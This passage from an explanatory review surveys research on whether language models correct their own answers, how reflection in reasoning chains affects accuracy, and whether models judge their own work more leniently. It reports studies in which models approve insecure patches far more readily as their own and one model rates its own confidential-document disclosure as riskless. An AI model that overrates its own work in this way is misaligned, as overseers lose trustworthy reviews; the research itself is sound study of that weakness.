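The same pattern appeared within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning problem. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each kind, and these ratings correlated with the average gain from review (ρ = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). Review raised accuracy by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who lives in which house from a set of clues. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where the prompt contains little to check an answer against.

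These gains are not all due to review. On the open-ended problems, the first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked for a critique and a new line of reasoning. The model might have scored as well if it had answered afresh with the same room to reason, but Stav and colleagues did not test this with a re-sampling baseline.

The doubt is strongest for their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 27 right answers out of 200 to 40, but it kept only 10 of its original 27 and corrected 30 of the 173 it had got wrong. A model that recognised its errors would be unlikely to lose most of its right answers, so it seems to have answered the questions afresh, with somewhat better luck or more reasoning the second time.

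Zhang tested a wider range of models (29, all open) and found losses as well as gains. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The largest gain on Corr2Cause was from 56.1% to 83.7%, by Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the largest loss was from 81.7% to 40.4%, by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

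Some of these numbers probably reflect the experimental set-up. Qwen3-4B started at 10.2% on GSM8K, which is implausibly low for grade-school maths and suggests that many of its first answers were cut short or unreadable. Zhang's prompts and token limits also differed between models, so although the effect of review varies a great deal, we can't tell from these counts which models are good at it.

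Zhang also tried to review only the answers that would benefit. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to determine whether to review it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with no review, 72.3% when it reviewed every answer and 86.0% when the classifier selected which answers to review. Review therefore corrected some wrong answers but made a larger number of right answers wrong. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not prove that every classifier was tested only on questions that had not been used to tune it.

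*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models gained 4.4% on average when they tried again with hints they had written themselves. Many of the hints were too general to use or contradicted themselves. None of these experiments included the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest models tested were GPT-5.2, which lost about a point on one task, and Gemini 3 Pro, which gained one to three points on tasks where it was already right at least 80% of the time.

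### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice the error or because it can't produce a better answer. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) attributed such failures to models not noticing errors. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects as they change places. Human annotators marked the first faulty step in each solution, if there was one, except in one task where a program did so. Five models then had to name that step or say that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right for 52.9% of the solutions. The human annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the errors were not hard to spot.

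To test whether PaLM 2 could fix an error without having to find it, Tyen and colleagues gave the harness the error's true location. The harness deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. On a task that involved tracking objects as they changed places, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the harness picked a step at random. On word sorting, it corrected 23.5%, compared with 11.8%. Using the true location roughly doubled the correction rate on these tasks, but most of the wrong answers remained wrong.

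PaLM 2 never read or explained its own mistake and only tried again from the last correct step, so the result is more about good starting points than self-criticism. Knowing the mistake's location is also a form of outside evidence. Even with it, the method turned three of the 45 right answers on the object task wrong (6.7%). Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model that was already 99% accurate would fall to 92.8%.

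*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, by Yin Li, seems to contradict them. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and had each review only the ones it got wrong. In one condition, Li also told the model where the error was.

| | Wrong first answers | Called wrong by the model | Repaired unaided | Repaired with a location hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
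| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse. These hints came from the models' own attempts to locate the error, which Tyen and colleagues had already found models do badly. A wrong hint directs the model to review a step that was correct. The two experiments are compatible, because an unreliable location can hurt even though a true one helps. DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without, which contradicts the claim in Li's paper that hints hurt all three models.

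Li's main finding is that DeepSeek, the most accurate model, repaired the smallest share of its errors, which the paper calls the accuracy-correction paradox. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates. The evidence for the paper's explanation, that stronger models make deeper errors, is even weaker. The models classified their own errors, and the shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from 30 cases, though they could come from nine. The explanation is plausible, because problems that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

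The column for errors the model called wrong is also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 rejected 82% of its wrong solutions, but Li did not ask it about its right ones, so it may reject most solutions regardless. Claude 3 Haiku rejected only 10% of its wrong solutions but repaired 29%, so it must have corrected some errors without recognising them, presumably by solving the problem again.

Tao and colleagues found that their models changed wrong answers in mathematics 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so the models had some ability to tell the two apart. For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Accuracy in mathematics still didn't rise, because there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4o began with about four right answers for every wrong one. If a third of its changes to wrong answers succeeded, it would have to change wrong answers 12 times as often as right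 ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

They then gave the models an oracle signal that identified wrong answers, so the models only had to fix them. With four options, a model that drops its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, somewhat better than guessing. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, about the same as guessing. Mistral Large corrected 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%, about half the rate expected from guessing.

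The signal did stop the damage, since the models kept at least 97% of the answers it marked as right. Mistral Large reached 77.6% accuracy, but a program that kept the right answers and guessed at the rest would have reached 83.3%. These models had trouble correcting errors as well as finding them, because a signal that an answer was wrong helped little when the model still favoured the same wrong reasoning or another wrong option.

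### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Most of these tests have a single right answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many possible answers but strict rules. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the right answer is five. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item.

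Three language models graded the items. When an item failed, the model that had written it explained what went wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. The review had outside help, because the graders identified the failures and the harness kept every item that had passed, so the rate could not fall.

In 85.4% of the failed revisions, the new item broke the same rule as the old one. Many of these repeats would occur by chance, because a few faults, mainly closeness to existing items, accounted for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at 74.7%, about 11 points lower than the observed rate. The gap suggests that models tended to repeat the fault they had just tried to explain. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers (κ = 0.54, where 1 is full agreement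 and 0 is chance).

The written reflection added little, and most of the improvement seems to come from having another attempt. Models that were only asked to replace the failed items did about as well as those that first wrote themselves keywords or step-by-step instructions. A full explanation of the failure worked best overall, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

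In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It noted the rule against copying from the test but wrongly reasoned that the riddle was not part of the test. After its review, it repeated this reasoning and submitted the riddle again.

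## Do the second thoughts of reasoning models change their answers?

A reasoning model may reach an answer in its chain of thought, write "Wait, let me double-check", and then reach the same answer by another route before it begins its reply. One chain can therefore contain several candidate answers, and comparing them shows whether the second thoughts changed the answer.

To find these answers, *First Try Matters* used a second language model, gpt-oss-120b, to read each maths problem and the numbered lines of a chain, and mark every line that gave an answer or was one trivial step away from one. For example, if the problem is to find the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line reads N = 123,456, the candidate answer is 456. A program then scored each candidate. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they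 reviewed from 100 chains.

The chains came from eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote 3,427 chains on five sets of math problems: two years of AIME (a hard American school competition), the easier AMC, OlympiadBench, and MATH-500 (the easiest). More than half of the chains came from the 60 AIME problems, because each model attempted each one 32 times.

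Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. It made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens according to the body of the paper, but about 15% to 41% according to the average token counts in the appendix.

### Few corrections, but few errors to correct

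The 2% is a share of all reflections, so it does not measure how often reflection repairs an error. A reflection on a right answer has nothing to correct, and the models' first answers were right 62% to 89% of the time, averaged over the five sets. A chain that states its answer seven times also adds six reflections to the count, regardless of how many errors it contained.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right for 461 of 500 problems and its final answer for 487. Reflection must therefore have corrected at least 26 of the 39 wrong first answers, or two-thirds, and more if it also made some right answers wrong. The model gave 6.94 candidate answers per problem on average, which makes about 2,970 reflections after the first answers, so 26 corrections would be 0.9% of them. If reflection had corrected all 39 errors, each in one step, the share would still have been only 1.3%.

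The same calculation gives a minimum repair rate for each set of problems.

| Qwen3-8B | First answer right | Final answer right | Minimum repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

The MATH-500 figure depends on how accurately gpt-oss-120b extracted the answers. If it extracted an intermediate result as an answer, the reasoning model would seem to have made an error and corrected it. With only 39 errors, a few such mistakes matter. In a separate test, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B when a detector found its first candidate answer, and it scored 94.4% on MATH-500. Relative to that score, continued reasoning still removed at least 15 of 28 errors.

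These figures leave out revisions made before the first candidate answer. If the expense agent misreads the limit but notices before stating a decision, the approval is its first candidate answer, and the method records no correction. This omission may matter most on hard problems, where the first candidate came later in the chain and fewer followed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 4.27 candidates on AIME 2024 and 6.94 on MATH-500.

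### When does the answer settle?

Researchers can also look for changes of mind that the text does not state, by interrupting the chain and making the model answer at once. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b as an agent in a small grid world, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It reasoned before every move, and they dated its commitment to that move as follows:

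1. They cut the reasoning at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart.
2. After each cut, they added a fixed ending that called for a move, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to left, right, up and down.
3. They took the most probable move as the model's preference at that point.
4. They dated commitment to the earliest cut after which the preference never changed again.

Across 1,276 decisions, the agent typically committed to a move about halfway through its reasoning (median 49%). When it also stated a choice in the text, it almost always did so after committing, by a median of 523 tokens. But its preferred move changed six times on average before it committed, so it did not simply defend its first idea.

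The later half also included work other than checking. A language model sorted the sentences by function and classed 45% of those after commitment as working on the solution, compared with 25% of those before it. Commitment can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the reasoning model gave one move a probability above 90%, its preference still changed later in 8.9% of cases. A check that finds no error leaves the preference unchanged, even if it would have caught an error had there been one.

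The halfway point is specific to this model and task. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located commitment at the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its answer. On maths, logic and science questions, gpt-oss-20b typically reached that sentence after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, but Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23%. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on search problems with several valid solutions, cutting its reasoning off at successive points and having the model continue from each. Nine in ten continuations ended in the original solution only once about 80% of the reasoning was kept.

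Scalena and colleagues also found real revision before models committed to an answer. The models often favoured another answer with some confidence and then dropped it. After committing, they often expressed doubt and rechecked their work, but this had little effect on the final answer. To test which part of the reasoning the answer depended on, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered numbers after the commitment point, and in 61% when they altered numbers before it and removed the later text.

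Expressions of doubt can still accompany real shifts in a model's likely answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activity. On easier, mostly factual questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, while on graduate-level science questions it became predictable only gradually. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in reasoning chains where the predicted answer or its confidence shifted a lot, but the evidence was inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as the shifts.

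### Losing and recovering a right answer

A model that reaches a right answer partway through its chain could also lose it by the end. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested five models that reason about images, forcing an answer after every line. Stopping each chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. But doing that requires knowing the right answers, and with so many chances, some early hits will be lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the main cause, because models lost a right answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

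Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the risk more directly in a small maths model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and took the first right one in each chain, whether or not the chain ended correctly. From each of these 379 points, they had the model continue four times. On average, 3.6% of the continuations lost the right answer, and at 348 of the points none did. A few problems accounted for most of the losses. Forcing answers more often revealed somewhat more losses, which, along with the different models and tasks, may explain part of the difference from Caldarella and colleagues' results.

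The same model could also recover from an error. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit a mistake and name a wrong answer as correct. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion (94.4%). However, models may correct a planted error more readily than one of their own. The result also shows that a forced answer can differ from the one a model would reach if allowed to continue, which is a reason for caution about commitment dates.

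Long chains tend to end in wrong answers more often than short ones, mainly because easy problems finish early. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy among chains still running fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But when they compared the same chains at the start and end of each 512-token interval, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points for the 1.5B model and 20 points for a 7B version.

Difficulty similarly distorts comparisons between reasoning chains with and without a change of approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, had GPT-4o look for such changes in over a million chains, mostly from small models, and found them in 6.3%. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of the chains with a change and 33% of those without. Adjusting for the problem shrank the gap from 18 points to about eight. The remaining gap may exist because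 changing approach does harm, or because models change approach when an attempt is already failing.

A prompt to reconsider worked better, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 answers (23% of those it first got wrong) and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones (also 23%). These equal rates give no sign that it could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

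### What happens without the second thoughts?

The most practical test is to remove the reflections and see how accuracy changes. In *First Try Matters*, a small model monitored Qwen3-8B's reasoning and ended it at the first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so Qwen3-8B made a quarter more errors. The researchers then added a classifier that used only the problem to determine whether to allow up to three candidate answers. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Other settings saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

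Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the reflections that affirm what came before. They noticed that models are less sure of the first word of such a reflection, often "Wait", than of that of other reflections. At those points the model could as easily have continued the solution. Their method therefore blocks "wait" whenever the model gives it a probability below a chosen threshold.

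Across five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7%, while average accuracy on four maths sets changed by no more than 0.7 points either way. These are the results at the threshold Liu and colleagues highlighted for each model, 0.7 or 0.9. Thresholds that high also block many reflections of other kinds, so the experiment shows that models can skip many second thoughts with little change in average accuracy, but not that the method identifies the useless ones.

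In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model reflected on the same problems. They averaged the model's internal activity at the start of reflective steps and subtracted the average for other steps. Adding this difference to the model's activity at the start of each new step made it reflect more, and subtracting it made it reflect less. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

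| | Less reflection | Normal | More reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1% (2,738) | 86.0% (4,001) | 86.9% (6,018) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89.2% (2,247) | 91.4% (3,315) | 91.9% (5,789) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.7% (2,993) | 93.1% (3,786) | 93.1% (5,029) |

QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy with a fifth fewer tokens, whereas the 8B model made over a quarter more errors. Easier problems needed even less reflection. On GSM8K, the 14B model used 43% fewer tokens and lost less than 0.1 points. For all three models, reflecting more than the normal amount added a lot of text but raised accuracy by less than one point.

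### Learning from chains that contain reflections

Reflection may be more useful as training material than as a check. *First Try Matters* collected reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. It made six training sets by cutting these chains after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then having the model that produced each chain write the reply. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest chains covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered 3,405. The study then trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

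Models trained on Qwen3-8B's chains were 4.05 points more accurate when the chains were cut at the sixth answer instead of the first, even though the training data covered half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, better first answers added 2.65 points and later corrections added 1.15. The researchers suggest that rechecking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new ones at the first attempt.

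A second experiment varied the share of training chains that contained at least one correction, because chains that keep repeating a right answer offer few examples of correction. As that share rose from zero to 100%, neither accuracy nor the ability to correct errors showed a clear trend. In every version, the candidate answer that followed a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. A chain with one correction may still teach a model little about correcting errors if the rest of the chain only confirms an earlier answer.

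Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models that the researchers tested before and after this training. It improved first answers by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 points in the 32B model, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

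## Does a model judge its own work more leniently than the same work from elsewhere?

Suppose the expense agent wrongly rejects a claim and then rates its decision 8 out of 10 for correctness. The rating is too generous, but the agent might also give the decision an 8 if someone else had made it. To test whether the agent favours its own work, an experimenter has to change who made the decision, or who seems to have made it, and keep everything else the same.

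A model could favour its own work in two ways. It could prefer its own text to other texts (self-preference), or it could rate the same text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own (self-attribution bias). Self-preference matters when a model has to choose between several answers, but in a review step the model usually examines only one, so self-attribution bias is the greater concern there.

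### Favouring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that language models rated their own texts above those by people or other models when human annotators considered the texts equally good. The three models tested could also recognize their own texts better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on selected examples) to be better or worse at this recognition, its preference for its own texts rose or fell correspondingly.

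A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even in tests that account for answer quality, a judge's confusion can look like bias. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer over a better one almost at random. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

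On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of beating a better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so its self-preference was 19 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, but only 0.3 points of that was self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, judged mostly by open models from 2024, controlling for how the judge rated other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the apparent bias. Reasoning step by step before the verdict did not reliably reduce the remaining bias, and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

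### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias by having a model rate its own work in the turn that produced it, in its next turn, or in a fresh context. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one task, the models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random ratings would give 0.5.

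GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 in the same turn. The ratings therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context, 8 in the next turn, and 11 in the same turn.

GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so a developer could not fully correct the bias by requiring a higher score. That would have worked if GPT-5 had added a point to every rating, which would also have left the order of the patches and the AUROC unchanged.

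The effect also appeared in judgements of risk. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action. Such reversals were extreme cases, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

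Placement had much less effect when another model had written the work. Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches, placing each patch in an assistant message as though the reviewing model had written it. Ratings were inflated mainly when the reviewer really was the author. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches falsely attributed to it, the AUROC was 0.99 in both placements.

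This is a problem for developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, because other models or people usually wrote those examples. The reviewer may do well on the test and then judge its own work more leniently in the finished pipeline. A threshold that stops most bad patches in the test would then let more of them through.

Falsely attributing work to models has inconsistent effects on how they judge it. It substantially shifted their judgements in a set of 200 ready-made scenarios about phishing emails, malware warnings and similar computer tasks. But when the researchers attributed ready-made essays to the ten models, seven rated them more harshly on average, with Gemma 3 27B's ratings falling by 2.4 points out of 10.

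Khullar and colleagues also varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to reason before it rated the security of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and its ratings of its own patches still became less accurate.

Only the experiment's test of code correctness had an independent measure of the truth, and an AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a reviewer that doesn't run the code, so good and bad patches may have been unusually easy to tell apart. The researchers also excluded cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. All the tasks were short, so the results don't show how large the bias would be after an agent had worked for hours.

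### Telling the model who wrote it

An obvious remedy for leniency would be to leave the work where it is and tell the model that someone else wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tested such statements in fresh contexts, where the prompt named the reviewing model as the author, named another model, or named nobody. The average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale.

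*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence about an event, a character, a setting or the style, so the selections did not reveal any model's way of writing. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

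Chae and colleagues paired 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had scored about equally without a label. They presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", and repeated each rating three times. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average. The actual source of a selection had no measurable effect.

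These results differ less than they appear to. A difference of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and the half point that Khullar and colleagues found is 5% of their range. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Telling a model who wrote something therefore seems to have a small effect that shows up clearly over thousands of ratings. The effect may also be larger for stories, which have no right answer, than for insecure code.

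Part of the difference came from judges lowering their scores when the work was labelled as another model's. Six of the ten judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label, compared with their scores without a label, and in all six the reduction was larger than the increase. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them under the "own" label. A harness that attributes the work to another model may therefore get a stricter review, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

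### Correcting an error in one's own answer

A model that rates its own work leniently might still correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* tested correction by inserting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then letting the model continue. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer. In the last column, the error was in the model's own answer and the experimenter added "Wait" after it.

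| Problems | Error in own answer | Error in user's message | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 very simple questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade-school maths problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The benchmark defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

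blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own error / accuracy with external error)

The blind spot rate for the grade-school problems is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average over models and problem sets was 64.5%. Commercial models had the blind spot too. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the grade-school problems when the error came from the user and 65.5% when the error was in its own answer.

These were planted errors, however, and some were as crude as 1 + 1 = 3. A model that would never make such a mistake can easily correct it once it tries. When researchers showed small models their own real errors as if they came from outside, the models corrected only about 4% to 11% of them. Most of the errors went uncorrected whether they were presented as the model's own or as someone else's, presumably because the models lacked the knowledge or skill to fix them. The blind spot therefore accounts for some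 failed reviews, but its size in the benchmark is a poor guide to how many more errors models would correct in practice if their work were presented as someone else's.

### Moving one wrong claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied the same asymmetry in agents. Their agents wrote intermediate reasoning in a marked part of the assistant message, called a thought block. The experiment went as follows:

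1. A model solved a problem, and the researchers added a thought block with a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
2. The model continued for two turns. The researchers kept the problem only if it did not point out the error.
3. They asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline they added nothing else. In the other conditions they first repeated the claim, word for word, in a user message, as the output of a calculator, or in a system message with the tag "memory".
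4. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

The researchers tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim in six of these combinations.

| Model and task | In thought block only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
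| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the added messages significantly increased the rejection rate. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations, including gpt-oss-20b on maths, already had high baseline rates, so they had less room to improve.

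Chen and colleagues attribute the increases to the role of the message that carries the claim, but the main comparison also changes how easy the error is to find. In the baseline, the model had to find the error in its reasoning. In the other conditions, a message had just repeated only the false claim, so the model didn't have to search for it. Tyen and colleagues found that locating an error is often the hard part of correcting it.

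The researchers tried to separate these effects with Qwen2.5-72B on maths. When they repeated the claim in a second thought block, the rejection rate was 23%, compared with 17% in the baseline and 70% for the memory message. Repetition alone therefore explains little of the increase here. However, they ran this control on only one model and one set of 30 problems.

A further test on the same problems suggests that the meaning of the "memory" tag mattered more than the system role. When the researchers replaced the tag in the system message with a nonsense word, the rejection rate fell from 70% to 30%. Plain brackets around the repeated claim, with no change of role, had produced a similar rate of 33%.

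The added messages also did not improve the final answers. Qwen2.5-72B answered 77% of the maths problems correctly in the baseline and 80% with the memory message. Llama-3.3-70B went from 70% to 57%, a drop of four problems in 30 that could be due to chance. The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the baseline made them look worse at correction than they were. Explicit rejection is still useful if an earlier error has to be flagged for a person or a later program.

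In a separate test, placement had a much larger effect on final answers. The researchers took maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and planted a false claim. The model adopted the claim in its final answer 83% of the time when the claim appeared in the model's own thought block, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This may be partly because each step of reasoning builds on the one before, whereas a model can ignore a separate message. However, when the outside claim was presented as a memory, adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

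### Reviewing in a new conversation

If a model judges its own work more leniently because of where the work appears in the conversation, moving the work to a fresh context should reduce the leniency. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, although a follow-up question in the same conversation can take less computation because the model can reuse what it computed for the earlier text. A review by a different model would also avoid self-attribution, but that model would have different abilities.

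*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four kinds of review by Claude Opus 4.6. The model first wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as business days. A program compared the problems listed in the reviews with the 150 planted errors.

The table shows average results over three runs, or two for the single review in the same session. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

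| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review (p = 0.26). The fresh session and the single review each found an average of about 1.4 of the five errors in each piece of work. The fresh session found more of the critical errors (40%, compared with 32%) and the single review found more of the less serious ones, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

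The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session had an advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding a problem with one run of the single review. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the program that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's original output. With the run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than every alternative.

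The remaining result is harder to interpret because the reviews were in different languages. The work and the reviews in the original session were in Korean, but the reviews in fresh sessions were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

Song's test is also limited by its planted errors, because the reviewer in the original session was looking for mistakes it had not made. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged work they had really produced, so Song's test could understate the value of a fresh session. For now, Khullar and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5's ratings is better evidence for moving the work to a fresh session.

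### Commitment, familiarity or training?

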